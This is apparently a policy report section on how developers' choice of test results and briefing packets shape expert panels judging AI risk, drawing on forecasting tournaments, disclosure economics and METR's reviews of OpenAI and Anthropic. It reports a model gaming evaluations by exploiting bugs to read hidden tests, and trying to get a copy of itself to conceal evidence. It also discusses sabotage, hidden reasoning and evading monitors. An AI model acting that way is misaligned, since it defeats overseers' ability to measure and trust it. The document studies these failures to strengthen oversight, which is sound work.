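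## What discussion and prior views do to the packet's influence

The auditors and doctors who showed order effects were judging a company or a patient they had never heard of. Many AI risk panelists have held opinions about AI for years, and a packet might hardly change their estimates if those opinions are firm enough. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people with opposed views on AI risk together to argue for weeks or months, and both times their views ended nearly as far apart as they began. But the institute asked them about catastrophe by 2100, while a panel reviewing a new model answers much narrower questions.

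### The 2022 tournament

The institute's tournament on existential risk had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, described its four stages to 80,000 Hours. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

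These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First private forecasts | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 2.54 |
| Final forecasts | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 2.09 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by only 18% in log-odds. In log-odds, the experts moved 29% of the way towards the superforecasters' first median, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. If each group had considered the other as accurate as itself, with independent errors, both should have ended at about 1.8%. Neither group has an obvious reason to defer to the other based on later results, since the two were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research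 Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Even the experts' drop from 6% to 3% may have had little to do with argument. Karger warns against putting much weight on the drop, since the news at the time could also have reassured people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the first medians include people who later left, their departure could explain part of the change.

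Participants in the same exchange also blamed the format. One typically waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Their complaints suggest that the tournament, though long, tested a rather weak form of discussion.

The tournament provides less evidence about the packet's influence than about discussion's. The organisers gave participants background information that included earlier experts' estimates where these existed. For AI, the list included several figures of 5% and the philosopher Toby Ord's one in ten. Participants presumably had this list when they made their first forecasts, and the two groups' medians still differed twelvefold, so the packet did not bring the groups to the same answer. It could still have shifted both groups' estimates. For example, superforecasters who would have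 said 0.1% without the list may have said 0.5% with it. No group worked without the background information, so the tournament can't show whether this happened.

Karger recalls a debate in which an expert based a forecast on one of these earlier estimates, from Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and they made no progress. The superforecaster was right to ask about the basis for the number. On other questions, people did change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. Discussion seems to have worked better when it added information than when people argued over whom to believe.

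Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They would find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as careful reasoners should, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will show them wrong. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If this explanation is right, a panel forecasting the next twelve months should be more willing to learn from its packet than a panel forecasting 2100.

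### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. This time participants also talked on video calls.

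Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the groups, measured in log-odds, shrank by about 8%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the project's arguments. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the new attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

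The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that people hadn't engaged properly, but the organisers found moderate evidence against this because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The second was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, on average.

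The other two explanations had more support. The groups disagreed about the long run, especially about timing. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while Hadshar and her co-authors give the sceptics' median as 2450. The groups also started from different assumptions, the sceptics that the world usually changes slowly and the concerned group that a more intelligent species tends to wipe out less intelligent ones.

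A packet is unlikely to settle a disagreement of this kind, because someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will probably distrust the same argument in a briefing document. Eighty hours of argument changed the sceptics' estimate by 0.02 percentage points. But they expected to raise it from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this only a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

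The prediction may be wrong, as the biosecurity experts' prediction about the virology test seems to have been. But a packet about a new model contains test results, which the developer often supplies. A panelist who ignores a company's reassurances may still respond strongly to its data.

### A public talk at Harvard

People with less fixed views shift them more readily, even after an hour-long event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

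About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The average, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

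| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

Before the talk, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates, so an organiser who saw only those answers couldn't have told whose views were settled. Recording a panelist's estimate before she reads the packet is useful, but it doesn't show whether she has just made the number up or has defended it for ten years. One speaker made most of the argument that evening, and the survey found that confidence rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale.

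The bottom row is weak evidence because it covers only ten experts. If experts moved up as often as people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. They also rated their own expertise, and only after the talk. Changes within a range don't show up either, so someone who went from 42% to 58% would count as unchanged.

The audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and even before it their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed a similar audience that heard a different talk, so the study can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of spending an hour on the subject and answering the question twice.

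The experts had probably heard most of the arguments before. If so, their steadiness shows only that they had already taken this evidence into account, not that they resist new evidence. The same may be true of the tournament's AI experts, many of whom must have known Ord's estimate long before an organiser showed it to them.

### Reading and talking

Citizens' juries offer a comparison for when panelists might change their minds, because jurors learn about an issue before they discuss it. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied one such jury on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion, which suggests that the people who choose a jury's information influence it more than the person who chairs its discussion.

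The 2003 study covered only one jury, and an information phase has an advantage if it comes first, because jurors then have the most to learn. A blog post, *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), cites research in which people who discussed the evidence changed their views more than people who only received it. The two findings are compatible, because reading could cause most of the change and discussion could add a smaller shift. The post treats that added shift as a danger, since members who influence one another can magnify a flawed argument. Simon Niemeyer, a co-author of the 2003 study, and his colleagues later argued in *How Deliberation Happens*, however, that people who reason poorly alone can reason well together under the right conditions.

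Discussion can fill gaps in the packet only if a panel member knows something it leaves out. A member who has read the laboratory trial, for example, can tell the others what it found. If nobody has read it, discussing o3's test score will not reveal the trial's results.

In Delphi feedback, unlike open discussion, members may see only the group's numbers, or the numbers with short reasons. Their answers usually move closer together from one round to the next. If each panelist moves 40% of the way towards the group's average in log-odds, the average stays the same and the spread shrinks by 40%. If the packet had pushed everyone's first estimate too low, the second round would leave that error in place and make the panel look much more certain of its answer.

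Feedback can also spread an error that only some members made. Suppose a developer's figure has pulled 12 of 21 panelists down to 0.5%, while the other nine have stayed at 2%. The organisers report the median, 0.5%, and everyone moves 40% of the way towards it in log-odds. The nine fall to about 1.2%, and the panel's log-odds average drops from 0.9% to 0.7%. If instead 12 had stayed at 2% and nine had fallen to 0.5%, the same procedure would raise the average from 1.1% to 1.4%. Reporting the median therefore reduces the packet's effect only if most members resisted it, and otherwise amplifies it.

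People in these studies are aware that their peers influence them. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that she has learned something. That makes sense if she has evidence of her own, but on a panel where everyone reads the same packet, her change of mind may only reflect a document that the others have also read. The two small Cybench groups' estimates drifted apart, which suggests that a panelist's estimate can depend heavily on whom she happens to talk to.

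Organisers can reduce these effects by circulating reasons before numbers and by asking each panelist to name the evidence behind any change to their estimate. If a panelist writes that a colleague pointed out a flaw in the test, the organisers can check that reason, whereas a panelist who writes "the others were lower" has learned little about the model.

### Questions about a new model

The packet's contents can matter even if, as the tournament and the adversarial collaboration suggest, experienced panelists are hard to sway. Under the weighting formula, with independent errors and no bias, the weight a panelist should give a developer's figure depends on how uncertain she is herself, even if she is equally open-minded in each case. Suppose she starts at 2% and reads a figure of 0.1%, whose typical error is 1 in log-odds. If her own typical error is 0.5, because she has thought about the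 question for years, the right weight is 0.2 and she should end at 1.1%. If it is 2, because she first met the question this morning, the right weight is 0.8 and she should end at 0.18%.

Panelists usually have no established opinion on a question such as "Will criminals using this model cause more than $100 million in damage within a year of its release?" The model may have come out only last week, and most of what they can learn about it is in the packet.

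Panelists also bring prior views to the packet. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, so a general sense of how dangerous the world is seems to affect their answers across questions. A lifelong sceptic might start with a low estimate for any new model. Prior views may matter less for near-term questions, since Karger told 80,000 Hours that people who disagreed about the long-run risks gave surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If their general outlook doesn't determine those forecasts, a packet may influence them more.

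Some direct evidence suggests that specific material changes such people's estimates. More than half of the forecasters who learned the result of the laboratory trial changed their estimates, although they had also seen one another's forecasts. The change of answer format changed the college graduates' answers much more, but they had no comparable expertise, so their answers are weak evidence of how much a panel's estimates would change. No published study appears to have given experienced panelists different packets about the same new model, with or without discussion afterwards.

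Until someone does, organisers could find out which panelists have settled views on the specific question being asked. Each panelist could give a range as well as a best guess before opening the packet, and say whether she has already answered a similar question. Someone who puts the chance of extinction between 0.1% and 0.2% may well put the chance of damage from a particular model anywhere between 0.1% and 20%.

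## What a developer can do by choosing what the panel sees

The developer decides which of its test results a panel sees, so the panel has to interpret missing results as well as the ones it receives. According to a well-known argument in economics, it should assume the worst about the missing ones.

### Reading silence

Suppose a test scores a model's safety from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest), with every score equally likely. The developer can withhold the score but can't lie about it, and the panel knows the developer ran the test. A developer with a 5 will publish it, so a panel that sees no score can rule out a 5, and the remaining scores average 2.5. A developer with a 4 now does better by publishing than by letting the panel assume 2.5. Once the 4s publish, silence implies an average of 2, so a developer with a 3 publishes too, and then one with a 2. Only a developer with a 1 gains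 nothing by publishing, so the panel should read silence as a 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this "unravelling" argument in 1981. If it held for AI, nobody would need to force developers to disclose their results.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders don't know whether the information exists. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. In equilibrium, developers with a 3 or more publish, and those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. Out of every seven silent developers, five ran no test and would have averaged 3, while two are hiding results that average 1.5, so the panel should estimate a silent developer's result at about 2.6. That estimate is right on average but far too favorable for a developer with a 1.

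If the panel were 90% sure the test had taken place, only developers with a result of 1 would keep quiet, and the panel would treat silence as a result of 1.7. Organisers can therefore make silence more informative by finding out which tests a developer ran, even if they never see the results.

AI panels are closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's, because nobody outside a company can list its internal tests. A developer may also have a good reason to withhold a result, such as the risk that it would help an attacker. The more often developers have such reasons, the less a panel can infer from any one omission.

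People also don't behave as the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Panels that estimate rare harms get almost no feedback, so they are likely to make the same mistake, much as Enke's participants forgot the hidden numbers. A VoxEU column on this kind of research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

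### The best of ten tests

A developer can also mislead a panel with the results it does publish. Suppose it runs ten equally noisy tests of the same risk and reports only the most reassuring one. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten results will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the truth. The table shows how this affects a panel that assumes the reported result is the only one, when the right answer is 2% and each test has a typical error of 1 in log-odds.

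| Tests run | Average shift, in standard deviations | What the panel reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.3% |

A panel that knows it was shown the lowest of ten test results can add the 1.54 back. The corrected figure is more precise than the result of a single ordinary test, with a typical error of 0.59 instead of 1, because the lowest of ten results varies less than a single result does. Seeing all ten would be better, since their average has a typical error of 0.32, but most of the harm comes from not knowing how many tests there were.

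A suspicious panel can't safely guess the number of tests either. If it assumes ten when an honest developer ran one, it will wrongly adjust a true 2% to 8.7%. Honest developers therefore have their own reason to want a way to prove how many tests they ran.

Tests from the same company probably share some of their errors, so picking the best one has less effect. If the errors of every pair of tests were correlated at 0.75, picking the best of ten would shift the result by 0.77 standard deviations, half as much as if the errors were independent. But publishing all ten wouldn't reveal the error they share.

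*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The site let a small group of companies test several private versions of a model and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers then submitted several private versions to the real site and again saw large gains. Submitting more versions could help even when the underlying models were identical.

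This is good evidence that AI companies will pick their best result to report when the rules allow it. But it comes from a public ranking, where companies want high scores, whereas a developer seeking approval would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. There seems to be no comparable study of safety tests, so it is unclear whether developers select those results in the same way.

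### Choosing the test

A developer that publishes every result can still gain by choosing which test to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In an example like theirs, a panel believes that 30% of new models are dangerous, and a regulator approves a model if the panel thinks the chance that it is dangerous is 10% or less. Without a test, the regulator approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves the 70% of models that are safe.

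The developer can do better with a worse test, one that passes every safe model and 26% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, the results are:

| | Safe | Dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Fail | 0 | 22 | 22 |

About 8 of the 78 models that pass are dangerous, or 10%, which is just low enough for the regulator to approve them all. The regulator now approves 78% of models, and all of the extra approvals go to dangerous ones.

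The panel knows exactly how the test works and makes no mistakes. It estimates the risk at 10% after a pass and 100% after a fail, which average to its original 30% when weighted by how likely each result is. If its estimates were later checked against the truth, they would prove perfectly calibrated. The test result is real evidence, unlike a bare assurance, and the panel is right to move from 30% to 10% after a pass.

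A stricter threshold would help here. If the regulator approved models only at an estimated risk of 1% or less, the developer would need a test that passed no more than 2.4% of dangerous models, and would win approval 70.7% of the time. Organisers could also choose the test themselves. Listing every test the developer ran wouldn't help, because the developer has hidden nothing.

Real developers can't tune a test this finely, because they would need a supply of dangerous models to find out that it passes 26% of them. They also have innocent reasons for using blunt tests, which are cheaper and quicker to run. The example assumes that the developer publishes a fail. A developer that hides its fails is selecting results as well as tests, and a panel that doesn't know this will trust a pass too much.

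### What else the developer decides

| The developer's choice | How it could lower the panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Which tests to run | It skips one on which it expects the model to do alarmingly well |
| How hard to push the model | It gives the model few attempts or basic tools |
| Which version to test | It tests a weaker or more restricted version than the one it releases or uses itself |
| What to redact | It removes a passage that a critic would need |
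| How long outsiders get | They finish only the quick tests, or finish after the release |
| Who can publish | It blocks or delays an unwelcome conclusion |

How hard testers push a model can matter as much as which model they test. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will probably fail if it gets one attempt. With ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once, and an attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success. A summary that gives only the 10% figure would still be accurate.

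Developers and testers make some choices for reasons unrelated to hiding results. Testers have to decide what counts as success, and a developer may have picked its tests before it knew what they would show. What one outside group has seen helps explain how these choices affect what outsiders learn.

### METR's evaluations of OpenAI models

METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviews companies' claims about them. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to their models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download.

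METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" of things that outside tests couldn't establish. A tester can't tell from a model's score, for example, whether training has taught the model to hide its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, so its trust in its own tests depended partly on what the company told it.

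Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the public report left out details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the final report came out. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. A panel reading the public report would have to take his word for that, but METR had seen the missing material and had less reason than OpenAI to play it down.

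In November 2025, METR again based its assessment of a model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly on OpenAI's assertions, this time about the model's expected capabilities, its training, the efforts to get the best performance from it, and the tools it could use.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on such material. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs to find out how a task's hidden tests worked. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

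| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An organiser could put any one of these figures in a packet without saying anything false, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. METR published all three but considered none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

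An independent evaluator's judgment that Sol falls below the threshold is only partly a second opinion on OpenAI's verdict. A panelist who reads it may treat it as fully separate, and if her packet also contains OpenAI's benchmark scores, she could count the same evidence twice.

OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found the disclosure somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that the company would report what it found. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A panel whose packet mentions no incidents has an even harder problem, because the developer may also have left them out.

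METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of that check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, METR has mostly reviewed the company's own written arguments that its models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage research or other work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full report, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and raw samples from earlier tests. It also asked employees questions, including whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic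 also completed an assurance checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, with some reservations. For instance, it thought Anthropic hadn't ruled out misaligned reasoning so simple that the model wouldn't need to write it down. It also noted that the published tests of Opus 4 didn't include very expensive set-ups, such as taking a vote among 1,000 of the model's answers. With these, Opus 4 could plausibly have completed software tasks that take a person an hour, although METR didn't think this would make it capable of dangerous sabotage.

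An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. A review should lead to such revisions, but a panel that receives only the final documents can't see how much the reviewers had to correct. METR handled this better in its 2026 reviews. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a later report on automated research, it published one review of the original text and another that took account of Anthropic's expected changes.

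The later report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

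METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey couldn't distinguish someone who thought the chance was 1% from someone who thought it was 49%. The survey also said that its results would help to rule the capability threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do.

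Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It didn't follow up in the same way with employees who gave reassuring answers.

Following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. In an invented example, four of 16 employees believe a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say that the model meets it. If the company questions only those six, it will correct three mistakes and count three employees who believe the model meets the threshold. If it questions everyone, it will also find the one who answered no by mistake and count the correct four. Righetti's practice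 of contacting reviewers whose answers looked wrong carried a similar risk.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement.

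Despite these problems, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It writes that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, but by then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. A panel that has to answer before a model's release can't wait for evidence from public use. If such a panel had read only the company's report, it might have had to choose between accepting weak evidence and rejecting a conclusion that METR later thought was right.

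Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it did not, and it asked for no redactions. A veto can bias the public record even if reviewers write exactly what they think. If three of ten reviews were alarming and companies blocked two of them, readers would see one alarming review out of eight. Anthropic reduced this danger by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had then not appeared, outsiders would have known that something was missing, which they cannot tell with Dye's silent developers.

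Nothing in METR's reports shows that OpenAI or Anthropic chose evidence to mislead METR. In the cases METR describes, the companies volunteered unflattering incidents and accepted criticism. But the reports do show that a company that wanted to mislead reviewers would have had several opportunities, and that a reader of the public documents would have had trouble telling whether it had done so.

### The case for withholding

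Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see, including commercial ones. Anthropic redacted details from the 2025 sabotage report such as how it filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR agreed that these could help competitors and thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest in transparency. Only a few of the redacted details affected its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 and details of how it differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic shared this information.

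Security is another reason to limit what the panel sees, since any organisation that can reach an unreleased model or read about its weaknesses is a possible target for thieves. According to its *Updates*, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

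A detailed risk assessment can also be dangerous, because a terrorist could use some of the information a panel might want, such as which step of making a virus a model helps with most. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues compared this to reporting software vulnerabilities, where publishing too much helps attackers but too little leaves others unprepared. They favoured publishing broad findings and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also thought the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive.

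A developer that reports a danger before it has a fix may face lawsuits or bad publicity, so workshop participants also suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Without that protection, a rule requiring disclosure might discourage companies from looking for dangers.

These arguments are stronger against publishing the material than against letting a few vetted people see it. Confidentiality can even give reviewers more access, because companies share more when they know the information won't leak. But a panel that can't see the material needs someone it trusts to say whether the omissions matter. For the 2025 report, METR assessed whether the redactions were limited in scope, whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance and whether they affected its own disagreements with the report. An organiser could include such an assessment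 in the packet without disclosing any secrets.

### Registers and signed statements

A register of tests would address the best-of-ten problem. Before each test, the developer would record which version of the model it would use, how hard it would push the model and what result would count as alarming. It would later add the result, or explain why there was none. The panel could then see that the developer had run ten tests and published one, even if the other nine were confidential.

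In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the records of 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the published articles, 94% of the trials had positive results, compared with 51% in the FDA's own analysis. Doctors who read only the journals couldn't have discovered this discrepancy because, without a full list of trials, they didn't know which ones were missing.

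AI tests are harder to register than drug trials. A trial takes years and involves many patients, while an engineer can test a model in an afternoon, and a company may run thousands of informal tests during training. Registering all of them would bury the panel in irrelevant entries. If the rule covered only formal tests, a developer could run a test informally and register it after seeing the result. A workable rule might cover any test of certain dangerous capabilities on a version close to release, and let an auditor sample the company's logs for unregistered tests.

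A register might also discourage testing, since a developer can't get an embarrassing result from a test it never ran, so organisers would also need a minimum list of tests. A register wouldn't show whether the tests were too easy.

A signed completeness statement is simpler. A senior executive would state that the company has given the organisers every relevant result except those on an attached list, which gives a reason for each omission. Hiding a result would then be riskier, because the statement could later be shown to be false. Financial auditors already ask managers for similar signed statements, but their professional standards don't let them treat these as sufficient evidence on their own.

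A sincere executive could also be wrong, because no one person knows about every test in a large company. Lawyers would probably limit the statement to "material" results, and the company would decide which results are material. METR's assurance checklists already serve part of this purpose, but they would be more useful to a panel if the answers were public. Even a vague answer would show panelists what the company wasn't prepared to sign.

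### Evaluators inside the company and regulators outside it

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for tests that nobody mentioned. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. It is too early to say how much such evaluators will see.

Shorter visits have produced results. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Neither company seems to have known about these vulnerabilities, so neither would have been likely to include them in a packet.

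But an embedded evaluator depends on the host for a desk, a login and introductions. She may come to like her colleagues or hope to be invited back. She also can't read everything, so the people who show her around influence what she finds. The workshop's participants thought an organisation shouldn't both provide services to a developer and audit it. An evaluator who helps a company fix its monitoring and then reports on its quality comes close to doing both. Jackson and colleagues mention assigning evaluators at random as one way to reduce such conflicts. A panel could also ask the evaluator what she requested and didn't get.

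Asking several companies the same questions makes refusals easier to spot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. If three companies had answered a question and the fourth hadn't, METR would have had good reason to wonder why. But the companies kept some control over publication. According to METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and participants could then approve the use of non-public evidence.

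The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and carry out its own evaluations, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. It can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission a false answer is therefore much riskier for a developer than leaving something out of a voluntary report.

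The Commission can request the results of a particular test only if it knows that the test exists, though it could begin by requesting a list of all tests. It also has to protect trade secrets, so an outside panel may never see what the Commission obtains. The Commission's most useful contribution to a packet might be a short statement on whether the developer's public account matches the confidential record.

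### Two briefings for one committee

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice before it decides on a new drug. The drug's manufacturer, known as the sponsor, writes one briefing document for the committee, and the FDA's staff write another. Members read both documents before the meeting, where they hear from and question both sides and then usually take a vote, which the FDA can overrule.

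The agency's staff can check the sponsor's claims as well as dispute them, because they have usually received the data on individual patients from the sponsor's trials. They can redo the analysis, check whether the sponsor changed its main measure of success partway through, and point out side effects that the sponsor played down in its summary. A critic who has read only that summary couldn't do any of this. For an AI panel, a second briefing would likewise be worth much more if its author had access to the developer's raw results.

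METR's review of the automated-research report is close to such a document. Anthropic presented its survey as evidence that the risk was very low, and METR explained why the survey couldn't support that conclusion and which other evidence could. A panelist who read both documents would know that Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion for different reasons, so she wouldn't mistake METR's agreement for an endorsement of the survey.

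An AI panel would inherit weaknesses from this arrangement. The agency's staff can also steer the committee, because they choose which problems to emphasise and what question it votes on. Preparing a second briefing takes months of skilled work. No AI agency has the FDA's routine access to raw data and its power to keep a product off the market until it gets the data.

Both briefings also mostly describe the sponsor's own trials. The FDA deals with this by discussing the design of major trials with sponsors before they begin, when it can still object to a test that would be too easy to pass. An AI panel that first meets when its packet is ready can't do this, because by then the developer has chosen and run the tests.

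## Experiments that could measure the packet's effect

Organisers control the packet, so they can give different versions to different panelists and compare the answers. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI risk panel. Economists have run similar experiments with recession forecasts, and much of the design carries over.

### Showing panelists different figures

In the simplest experiment, the organisers randomly assign panelists to three groups. Everyone reads the same packet, except that one group's copy contains the developer's real figure, another's contains a different figure and the third's contains none. Each panelist then gives one private estimate.

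The effect of including the figure is the average log-odds in the real-figure arm minus the average in the no-figure arm. An organiser needs to know this effect when deciding whether to print the figure. Comparing the two arms with figures gives the anchoring index in log-odds, although here the index includes learning as well as anchoring. This second comparison better isolates the effect of the number because the two arms differ only in the number, whereas seeing any figure at all may make people think harder about the developer or feel surer of their answer.

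In the arm with a different figure, telling panelists that a developer published 10% when it published 0.1% would be a lie. Panelists who found out would have reason to distrust every later packet.

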